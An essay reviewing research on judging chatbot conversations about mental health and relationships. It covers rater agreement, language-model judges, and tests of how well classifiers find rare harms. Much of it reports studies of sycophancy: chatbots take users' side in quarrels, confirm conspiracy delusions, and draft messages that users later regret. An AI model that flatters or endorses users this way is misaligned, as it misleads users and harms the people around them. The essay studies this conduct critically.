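Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems. They rated each reply on eight aspects of safety and quality. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings due to real differences between replies. The correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below 0.40, a common minimum. On one aspect, another chance-corrected measure was −0.20, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

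They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong judgment matters most, and least about ADHD.

The replies themselves could explain part of the low reliability. If four modern chatbots mostly give similar, passable answers, psychiatrists have little real variation to detect, and small differences of opinion will obscure it. But the gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. They differed over whether to put safety first, keep the person engaged, or pay more attention to cultural background. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might approve of a reply that immediately gives a suicidal man a hotline number, while one who wants to keep him engaged might see it as a way of ending the conversation.

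The benefit of averaging ratings depends on why the psychiatrists disagree. If the disagreements were random, and one psychiatrist's reliability were 0.2, the average of 16 psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.8. If the disagreements come from different views of good care, adding psychiatrists makes the average more stable, but it still depends on which schools of thought the researchers recruited from, and it may not match what any of the psychiatrists would recommend. With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each view is.

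Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). The two studies used different statistics, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Agreement may have been higher because the second study had a narrower subject, whether a chatbot detects a risk of suicide and responds to it. Clinicians may agree that a chatbot missed a warning sign and still disagree about the best thing to say next. Other possible reasons are that clinicians in the second study read whole conversations and that the chatbots may have differed more in quality.

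Inferring a person's condition is even harder. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses in which clinicians' corrected agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. They also cite a review that found clinicians predict suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Someone reading a transcript can't ask questions or watch the person's face, as clinicians usually can.

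### Judges without clinical training

Researchers often use cheaper judges. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people who worked in roles such as teacher, personnel officer, fitness coach and counsellor. These judges compared advice on self-discipline from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular replies on the discussion site Reddit, without being told which was which, and ranked both models above even the top-voted human reply. The models' lead grew when the researchers asked the judges to imagine the person following the advice for several months.

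The models' replies may have won partly because they were more thorough. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit replies 113.

The wording of the question also affected which replies raters preferred. In a second experiment, 49 raters compared human and GPT-4o replies after a language model had edited them. They judged the edited human replies better overall but the edited GPT-4o replies better for long-term benefit. The raters were predicting in both cases, and nobody followed up with the people who had asked for help.

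In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay raters notice what the researchers call endorsing, which is when a chatbot agrees with the user's account of who or what is to blame. Endorsing differs from soothing, where the chatbot comforts the user, and from reframing, where it offers another way of seeing things. For example, "That sounds exhausting" is soothing, and "Your sister is clearly jealous of you" is endorsing.

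The researchers collected about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. They told the model to answer as a close friend or as a therapist, or gave it no role. Both roles made it more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Lay raters still judged the versions about equally helpful and desirable.

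When two clinically trained raters both marked a reply as endorsing, the majority of lay raters spotted it only 60% of the time. They correctly passed 86% of the replies that weren't endorsing. If 30% of replies endorse, lay raters would flag about 28%, but about a third of those flags would be wrong. Lay raters could therefore estimate reasonably well how common endorsing is and still be poor at identifying which replies do it.

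The paper's title is a little misleading, because the lay raters were reading strangers' posts and were not the users themselves. A user might be better or worse than a rater at noticing that the chatbot had taken her side. The chatbot also isn't always wrong to take her side. Sometimes the sister she describes as jealous really is jealous, and a clinician reading one post can't check.

### Language models as judges

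Clinicians can't read a million conversations, so researchers increasingly have language models do it and check a sample against human judgments, often with good results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, corrected agreement between language models and clinicians was 0.76 to 0.81, about the same as among the clinicians. Chi and colleagues also found substantial agreement between their two model judges and clinically trained raters.

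A model whose ratings match clinicians' ratings this closely can substitute for another clinician on that task, but its ratings will also repeat any mistakes the clinicians share.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports raw agreement between Claude and people who labelled 100 conversations. Agreement was 93.9% on whether a conversation was just a request for written content, 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation, and 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user.

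The last figure, 89.8% agreement, shows why chance matters. In the main analysis, Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. If pushback were as rare among the labelled conversations, a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 90% of the time. At a pushback rate of 10%, 89.8% agreement comes to about 0.43 after correcting for chance. The true corrected figure is probably higher, because pushback was probably more common in the labelled conversations. They came from users who had sent feedback or reported bugs, which people often do after a chatbot refuses them something.

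### Looking for rare harms

A classifier can be right about nearly every conversation and still be wrong about half of those it flags. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations, this gives:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |

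Only 900 of the 1,899 flags (47%) are correct. This share is called precision, and the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches (90% here) is called recall. Precision is low because harmless conversations are so much more common that even a tiny error rate among them produces 999 false flags.

Some real problems are rarer than this. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of only 8%.

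Counting flags also gives the wrong total. In the example, the classifier flags 0.19% of conversations, almost twice the true share of harmful ones. Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates, but small mistakes in those rates can change the estimate a lot. If they assume the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations when it actually flags 0.15%, they will conclude that 0.16% of conversations are harmful, when the true share is 0.1%.

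A small check can't establish a classifier's error rate. If researchers read 100 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, about 97% of its flags would be wrong. Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations gives a direct estimate of precision. Finding out what the classifier missed is harder, because a reader would have to read about 10,000 unflagged conversations to find a harmful one.

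False alarms also make progress look smaller than it is. If a new version of the chatbot caused half as much harm, the number of flags in the example would fall by only 24%, because the false alarms would remain.

### Tone in emotional conversations

For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Claude sorted about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and identified 131,484 as emotional. Anthropic then examined how users' tone changed in the emotional conversations with at least six user messages, excluding role-play. Claude rated the user's tone in the first three and last three messages on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

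On average, people's tone became slightly more positive in conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and relationships. The most common result was no change, and large shifts either way were unusual. Anthropic finds the absence of clear downward spirals reassuring. It is decent evidence that such spirals aren't typical, but if one conversation in a thousand ended in despair, it would hardly show in the overall distribution.

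Even a real improvement in tone doesn't necessarily mean that people felt better. Conversations often start with a problem and end with "Thanks, I'll try that," whether or not the advice was any good. Anthropic notes that people may also present a problem in negative language and then discuss it more neutrally. The analysis had no comparison group to show how much people's tone would have improved anyway.

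Moreover, Anthropic told the classifier to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. The instructions include the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which counts as positive. That is a sensible rule for measuring tone, but anyone who cared about that user's wellbeing would be alarmed. (On standard tests, the classifier matched the official labels for 92.4% of film reviews and 67.6% of tweets. The tweets had three possible labels instead of two.)

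The analysis did not follow users beyond a single conversation, so it does not show whether any improvement lasts. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might well end her chat in a better mood because the chatbot took her side. Her tone would become more positive, but a month later she might no longer be speaking to her sister.

### Outside researchers and Claude's conversations

The companies that hold chatbot logs mostly choose which questions to study with them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The groups could publish unwelcome findings, but to protect users' privacy, they received only totals and descriptions of sets of conversations.

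The Oxford group's study comes closest to measuring wellbeing. In its early results, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, and seemed satisfied where Claude simply helped. They pushed back where Claude refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged where it was eccentric. The researchers also found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another much as they were in a study of everyday internet browsing.

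These links don't show that warmth makes people happy, because cheerful users may bring out a warmer style in a chatbot. Claude also judged both the user's feelings and the chatbot's behaviour from the same transcript, so a general impression that the chat went well could raise both ratings, much as a good mood can raise someone's answers to two questions on the same questionnaire.

The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations, and that they set the direction in nearly three-quarters. The third group, METR, is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It studied how much time Claude saves programmers. METR could compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. The Oxford group had no comparable record of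 how users felt.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges several faults in the method. Nobody has validated its judgments of users' emotional states. An earlier check covered only topics, and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description. If Claude has to answer a question about every conversation, it will give an answer even when there is no basis for one. In Anthropic's invented example, Claude concludes that a user dislikes running because she asked for book recommendations. If Claude is asked what went wrong, it will find something wrong even with ordinary conversations, and may describe simple agreement as "uncritical sycophancy".

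Outside researchers couldn't read the conversations to catch such errors. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories with Claude's users. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had caused the tool to make errors.

### Does writing about loneliness mean being lonelier?

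Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, judged people's condition from their public posts. They found Reddit users who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a forum about the companion app, then collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

The researchers compared Replika users with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, forums about voice assistants, or general forums about films and cute animals. To make the comparison fairer, they used each person's earlier posts and activity to estimate how likely that person was to be a Replika user, then compared people with similar likelihoods. That left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

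They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change among Replika users − change among similar people in the comparison group

If posts expressing loneliness rose from 0.5% to 1.2% among Replika users and from 0.5% to 0.6% in the comparison group, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. The actual estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Language | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with general forums |
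|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Interpersonal focus | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

The researchers measure interpersonal focus by counting words, and they treat its rise as a good sign. Grief-related language also increased relative to the first two groups, but not relative to people in general forums.

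The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier. It can't remove the effect of something that happened around the time they started posting, such as a break-up. Some people may also have come to the forums because of bad news about the app. In early 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users. Someone may also have talked to Replika for months before writing about it, so the first post may not mark the start of use.

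The language measure can mistake a change of subject for a change in loneliness. The loneliness classifier looks for words and short phrases typical of lonely posts, and is about 90% accurate on test data. Constant errors cancel out in the comparison, but errors can change when people write about something new. By definition, everyone in the Replika group began posting in Replika forums at the start date. The classifier could easily count a post such as "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" as lonely language, although the writer is reporting an improvement.

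The classifier also measures the proportion of posts that are about loneliness, so someone who writes 4 such posts out of 400 one year and 4 out of 200 the next has doubled her proportion without writing about loneliness more often. This may matter because Replika users' posting frequency fell relative to two of the three comparison groups.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed users of companion apps, 15 at first and then 3 more to check that no new themes came up. Many described comfort, a place to talk without being judged, or a chance to practise. One man used a chatbot character to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Others described drawbacks. One woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me", and that when she tried to put human company first, she ended up in bed chatting with Replika.

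Users reported both relief and withdrawal in the interviews, so these don't simply contradict the language measures. The interviews also can't confirm that loneliness rose, because the interviewees were not drawn from the people whose posts the researchers had analysed, and several had never used Replika.

The rise in suicidal and depressed language makes it harder to dismiss the result as a change of topic, and it would be worrying if it reflected how people felt. But people may also become more open about such thoughts after finding a forum where others talk about them. To tell openness from distress, researchers could leave out posts in the Replika forums and ask the same people to complete a loneliness scale several times over the year. The interviewees answered three questions from the UCLA scale and reported moderate loneliness on average, but they did so only once.

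## When users approve and outsiders object

Users are the best judges of whether a conversation with a chatbot comforted them, but they are much worse at judging whether the beliefs they took from it are true, how much they are to blame for a quarrel, and how their behaviour affects other people.

False beliefs are especially hard to report, because people stop holding a belief once they see that it is false. If researchers ask users "Did the chatbot mislead you?", those it never misled and those it is still misleading will both answer no. When users are asked who is to blame for a conflict, they lack information and also have a stake in the answer. The woman who quarrelled with her sister knows her own reasons but has to guess at her sister's, and she would rather not be the one to apologise. She may learn about effects on other people only if someone tells her, and her sister won't do so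 if the two are no longer speaking.

A user and an outsider can disagree about the same question, such as whether the user was in the wrong. The disagreement is clearest when the user also likes the conversation that the outsider thinks misled her.

### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values or what she did next, so the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads to one of these results.

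Anthropic illustrates the three kinds with a user who is going through a bad patch with a partner:

| Kind of potential | Example | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms without question that the partner is manipulative | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgments | Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Claude drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it as written | 1 in 6,000 |

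Other cases are much more severe. In one recurring pattern, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user, with replies like "CONFIRMED". In another, users had Claude write nearly every message to someone they were dating and say how long to wait, in hours, before sending it.

Such cases are rare overall but more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

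### Within one level

A smaller model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for conditions that might make them worse, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Claude's rating matched the person's in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%.

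The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". Random guessing would be within one level 62.5% of the time if the four levels were equally common.

The lenient test also doesn't count the mistakes that matter most here, because Sharma and colleagues' main comparisons combine moderate and severe conversations and leave out mild ones. Claude rated about 1 conversation in 60 as mild for distorted beliefs and 1 in 245 as moderate. If it had wrongly rated one in ten of the mild conversations as moderate, they would make up roughly 40% of the moderate group. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and one person's check of 50 conversations can't make them precise.

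### More thumbs-up than average

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues assessed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of positive ratings in each group of conversations with the share in the whole set. They also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual harm, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

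| | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Distorted value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Distorted actions | Above average | Below average |

The right-hand column makes sense given what users can notice. A user who lost a friend over a message Claude wrote for her knows that she regrets sending it, but one who now believes that her neighbours are spying on her thinks Claude helped her find out.

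But the researchers' definitions also produce part of this pattern. They count remarks like "I should have listened to my own intuition" as signs of distorted actions and remarks like "you've opened my eyes" as signs of distorted beliefs. Users are unlikely to press thumbs-up just after writing the first or thumbs-down just after writing the second, so the ratings mostly reflect what they had already typed.

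The result for value judgments is the weakest. While developing the classifier for actual harm of this kind, the researchers couldn't find a real example to test it on, and it detected none in the 1.5 million conversations. It flagged some in the feedback data, but it's hard to know what those were.

The high approval of conversations with mere potential also has a problem, because the way Claude rated the conversations may inflate it. Sharma and colleagues instructed Claude to rate distorted beliefs as less severe, or not to count them at all, if the user kept questioning the chatbot's claims. This makes sense for measuring risk, since users who argue back are less likely to be misled. But they are presumably also more likely to give the chatbot a thumbs-down. Suppose Claude makes the same false claim to 100 people, of whom 40 object and press thumbs-down while 60 accept it and press thumbs-up.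 Approval is 60% among all 100 people, but 100% if the researchers leave out those who objected.

### Choosing the chatbot's verdict at random

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They then experimentally varied whether a chatbot agreed with people and had everyone rate it.

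The researchers compared the models with human judgments, which for 3,027 requests for advice came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. They excluded the many replies that neither endorsed nor criticised what the person had done. Among the rest, humans endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher.

They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers used the top comment as the standard and chose only posts where it went against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

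This comparison exaggerates how lenient the models are. The human rate is zero only because of how the researchers chose the posts. A second group of people would also disagree with some of the top comments, and each disagreement would count as siding with the writer. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold up with other standards, such as the judgments of paid online raters. After Shaoshuai Meng criticized their work in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), they also acknowledged in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human standard is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

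The three experiments had 2,405 participants, including 1,604 in the two covered by the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). In two experiments, people imagined they had written a Reddit post whose top comment disagreed with them, then read a reply that sided with either them or the commenter. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified or one instructed to treat it as unjustified.

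People whose chatbot took their side in the real quarrel rated themselves more in the right, at about 5.2 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves, by about half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those whose chatbot had agreed with them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

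Nobody else judged the real quarrels, so perhaps many of these people had nothing to apologise for. But because they were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups must have been about equally at fault on average. Their views of their own behaviour still differed by a full point, so at least one group was wrong on average, even though we don't know who was to blame in each quarrel. Its members could not tell that the researchers had fixed the chatbot's verdict in advance.

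Participants described the two versions as objective about equally often. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, one reason may be that sycophantic replies often sound neutral. When a man asked whether he was wrong to have pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with wanting to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred.

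In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that research on sycophancy doesn't study how people perceive the replies. The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected also partly answer this objection. After discussing real quarrels with a chatbot, people rated the agreeing chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The difference in quality is surprisingly small, given that the other chatbot condemned their behaviour.

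Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether agreement made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people with the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those with the neutral one. So criticism may account for much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can become surer that they behaved well without blaming the other person more.

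### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it on topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People who used the agreeing chatbot felt more understood, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, and their mood and general emotional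 state did not differ detectably.

This result does not depend on an outsider's judgment, and the users' two reports can both be accurate. The researchers suggest that an agreeing chatbot makes human company seem worse by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt clearly more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, while those who used the agreeing one felt almost equally understood by both.

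If this explanation is right, her friends may be as good to her as before, and only her standards have changed. She could still be worse off, because finding one's friends disappointing is unpleasant. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with the agreeing chatbot expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough. The longer trial found no sign that people withdrew from others.

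An outsider, however, would have had reason to object to the agreeing chatbot's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed it and found that it was more self-focused and showed less concern for others.

### Asking people whether they are special

Flattery could also give people too high an opinion of themselves. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) checked for this among 1,284 users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Users rated the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely). The average was 2.19 when they started and 2.18 in week four.

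People who respond to the statement are only reporting what they believe about themselves, which they can do well even if they don't know that their opinion of themselves is inflated. A man who has become convinced that he is a prophet will probably agree with the statement. He can't report that his belief is false, but researchers can still be suspicious if his score jumps in four weeks, because his abilities are unlikely to have changed that fast.

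The question could therefore detect inflated self-regard, but the study was poorly suited to finding it. If one user in a hundred had gone up by two points, the average would have risen by only 0.02 points. The reported statistics don't rule that out, since they are compatible with an average rise of up to about 0.03. Counting the users whose scores rose sharply would be more informative than comparing averages. The study also had no comparison group and included only users who answered in week four.

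The question about special abilities also asks about the wrong kind of self-regard for most users. Someone who has become certain that her sister is to blame for every quarrel between them may not think she has any special abilities, while a good violinist can truthfully say that she does.

Ibrahim and colleagues had a better design for detecting flattery's effects because it compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. Participants rated themselves against the average person and against specific people they knew. After three weeks, the agreeing chatbot had no clear effect on how they compared themselves with the average person (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26) or with people they knew (0.11, p = 0.08). The second result leaves room for a small effect, and a person could overrate herself against her sister without feeling superior to people in general.

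### Do users misjudge their own interests?

People might conclude from these studies that users are bad judges of what is good for them. The argument needs four premises:

1. Outsiders can tell which conversations mislead users.
2. Those conversations harm the users.
3. Users approve of them.
4. By approving, users are judging that the conversations were good for them.

Outsiders hear only one side, but that doesn't undermine the first premise, because Claude hears only that side too. A clinician who reads the woman's chat can therefore see that Claude has no good grounds for calling her sister a narcissist, even if the sister is one. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues' instructions count confident claims about someone's hidden feelings or motives as distortion. Such claims matter a great deal in their results, because other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject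 of distorted beliefs.

The woman may have thirty years of evidence about her sister that she never typed, so her belief can be justified and true even if Claude's claim is unjustified. Outsiders can therefore tell whether a chatbot was overconfident more easily than they can tell whether a user was misled. Their judgment is more reliable when a chatbot endorses a false medical claim or says that someone is a prophet, because the user's private knowledge is less relevant.

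One objection to the second premise is that a conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to that of a doctor, who has a lot of influence over what patients believe and do, and usually uses it for their good. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. That is about one in ten of the conversations rated moderate or severe for distorted beliefs, and one in fifty of those rated moderate or severe for distorted actions. The true shares could be higher, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot, or lower, because false alarms can make up much of the count when a harm is this rare.

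Some of the harm may also fall on other people. If the woman never apologises, her sister may be hurt while the woman is no worse off. This would be a good reason to object to the chatbot's advice, but not evidence that the woman had misjudged her own interests.

The best evidence of harm to users comes from the messages they regretted. Users gave these messages low ratings, so they agreed with outsiders. Many of these users may have liked the message when Claude drafted it. If so, their own regret is enough to show that they misjudged it. But the feedback data contain no earlier ratings from the same people, so nobody can tell how often approval turned into regret.

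One objection to the third premise, that users approve, is that people who give feedback are unusual. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with both ordinary and supportive conversations. In ordinary conversations, 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users give a rating, so half of the ratings are positive. If gratitude makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate supportive conversations, 67% of those ratings will be positive, although users are no more satisfied. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a mixture of coding and personal conversations can't explain it. But someone who has just been told she was right may be especially eager to give a rating, whatever the subject.

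The experiments don't have this problem, because participants rated the chatbot whether or not they felt strongly about it, and they still preferred one that agreed with them. So there is good evidence that people tend to like a chatbot that takes their side, but much less about what they think of severe cases, which researchers couldn't ethically create.

The fourth premise is the weakest. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They often said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. They may have judged the chatbot quite accurately. Likewise, a user who gives a thumbs-up may mean that the response was kind, without judging whether the advice was good.

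People may also reasonably want someone else to decide. Sharma and colleagues distinguish deference from disempowerment and suggest that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. For example, a man arranging his father's funeral might send all the relatives messages that Claude wrote, without changing them. An outsider might worry that the words aren't his. The man knows they aren't, and would do the same again because it leaves him more time with his mother.

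Deferring to a chatbot is riskier when someone does it because she thinks the chatbot is impartial. In the experiment on real quarrels, the researchers had fixed the chatbot's verdict before anyone described their quarrel, and people still called it objective. If the woman asks a chatbot like that who was to blame, she is wrong about what kind of advice she is getting, however much she likes it. She isn't making that mistake if she knows that it always takes her side and wants that for an evening.

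## Whether the user or the outsider should have the last word

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister knows that her chatbot always takes her side, but she says she is doing fine. A friend who has read the conversations thinks she isn't. The person more likely to be right may not be the one who should decide what happens next. A smoker's doctor may know better than he does what cigarettes will do to his lungs, but the smoker still decides whether to smoke. The arguments for users are partly about who should decide, while the arguments for outsiders are mostly about who is right, so the two sides may be answering different questions.

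### The case for the user

The most familiar argument is that nobody else feels the user's life:

1. How a person's life feels to her is a large part of how well it goes.
2. Only she feels it.
3. If only one person feels something, that person is the best judge of it.
4. So she is the best judge of a large part of her own wellbeing.

Philosophers call the special standing of people's reports about their own minds first-person authority. Richard Rorty held that some of these reports are incorrigible, meaning that nobody else can correct them. If you say that something looks red to you, I can check whether it is red but not whether it looks red to you. According to an article from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Hare and Vincent apply this idea to happiness and conclude that we will always know best how happy we are at the moment.

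The third step is doubtful, because feeling something is different from judging it. To fill in a questionnaire, the woman has to turn weeks of feelings into a number, and she can do that badly even though the feelings were hers. *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge* discusses Quassim Cassam's distinction between trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you think it is raining, and substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing whether you are in love. Substantial self-knowledge takes evidence and effort, and other people may sometimes know such things about you better than you do. "How do you feel right now?" is close to the trivial end, and "Is your life going well?" is much further from it.

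A second argument is that outsiders import their own ideals:

1. To judge how someone's life is going, an outsider needs some standard of a good life.
2. Good lives differ a lot.
3. Outsiders' standards mostly fit the kind of life that would suit the outsiders.
4. So outsiders will underrate good lives that are unlike their own.

Some evidence for this comes from outside chatbot research. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people record their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no sign that the patients were less happy, but healthy people expected to be much less happy on dialysis than the patients were. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reviews research on similar mistakes in predicting how strong feelings will be and how long they will last, and on people's tendency to project their present feelings onto others.

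In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner requires theories of wellbeing not to rank some kinds of life above others, because good lives are so diverse. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects this rule but agrees that many kinds of life are good, and he thinks a list of goods could allow for that diversity. If so, the third step fails for some standards, such as whether anybody would notice if the user fell ill. An outsider who asks that isn't describing his own tastes, as he probably would be if he insisted on three close friends and a weekly dinner party.

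The third argument is about paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good:

1. The user is a competent adult who is content with his chatbot.
2. Changing the chatbot for his own good would interfere with a choice that mainly affects him.
3. It is wrong to interfere with such choices.
4. So nobody should change it.

John Stuart Mill defended the third step in *On Liberty*, partly because people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. The second step is harder to defend. Someone who locks a man's phone is clearly interfering, but a company has to decide how warm to make its chatbot, and no setting leaves every user's choice alone. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a company takes away a version that people already rely on.

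Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that others should leave the man alone, not that he is doing well. A researcher can conclude from his answers that he is worse off than he thinks without interfering with him.

### The case for the outsider

Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who studies happiness, argues in *Do We Know How Happy We Are?* (2007) that people misjudge even their current feelings. Moods are easy to miss because they aren't about anything in particular. You may notice a low level of anxiety only when it stops, as with the hum of a fridge. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* argues that people could in principle be happy without realising it, just as they can be absorbed in a daydream without realising that their minds have wandered.

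As an argument for outsiders, this needs a further step:

1. People have feelings that they don't notice.
2. Those feelings affect how good their lives are.
3. So people can be wrong about how good their lives feel.
4. Outsiders can tell when they are wrong.

Haybron gives good reasons for the first three claims, but they don't establish the fourth. A husband may hear that his wife is tense before she notices it, but a clinician reading her chats can't hear her voice and will often know less about her mood than she does. Haybron's argument is therefore mostly a reason to improve self-report, for example by asking people about their mood at random moments or about signs of tension such as poor sleep.

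*What can we learn from happiness surveys?* warns that if people don't know how happy they are, measuring happiness by self-report is in jeopardy. Random assignment removes much of this problem, unless the chatbot changes what people notice about their feelings. A chatbot that keeps asking people how they feel could lead them to report more anxiety than the control group even if they were no more anxious.

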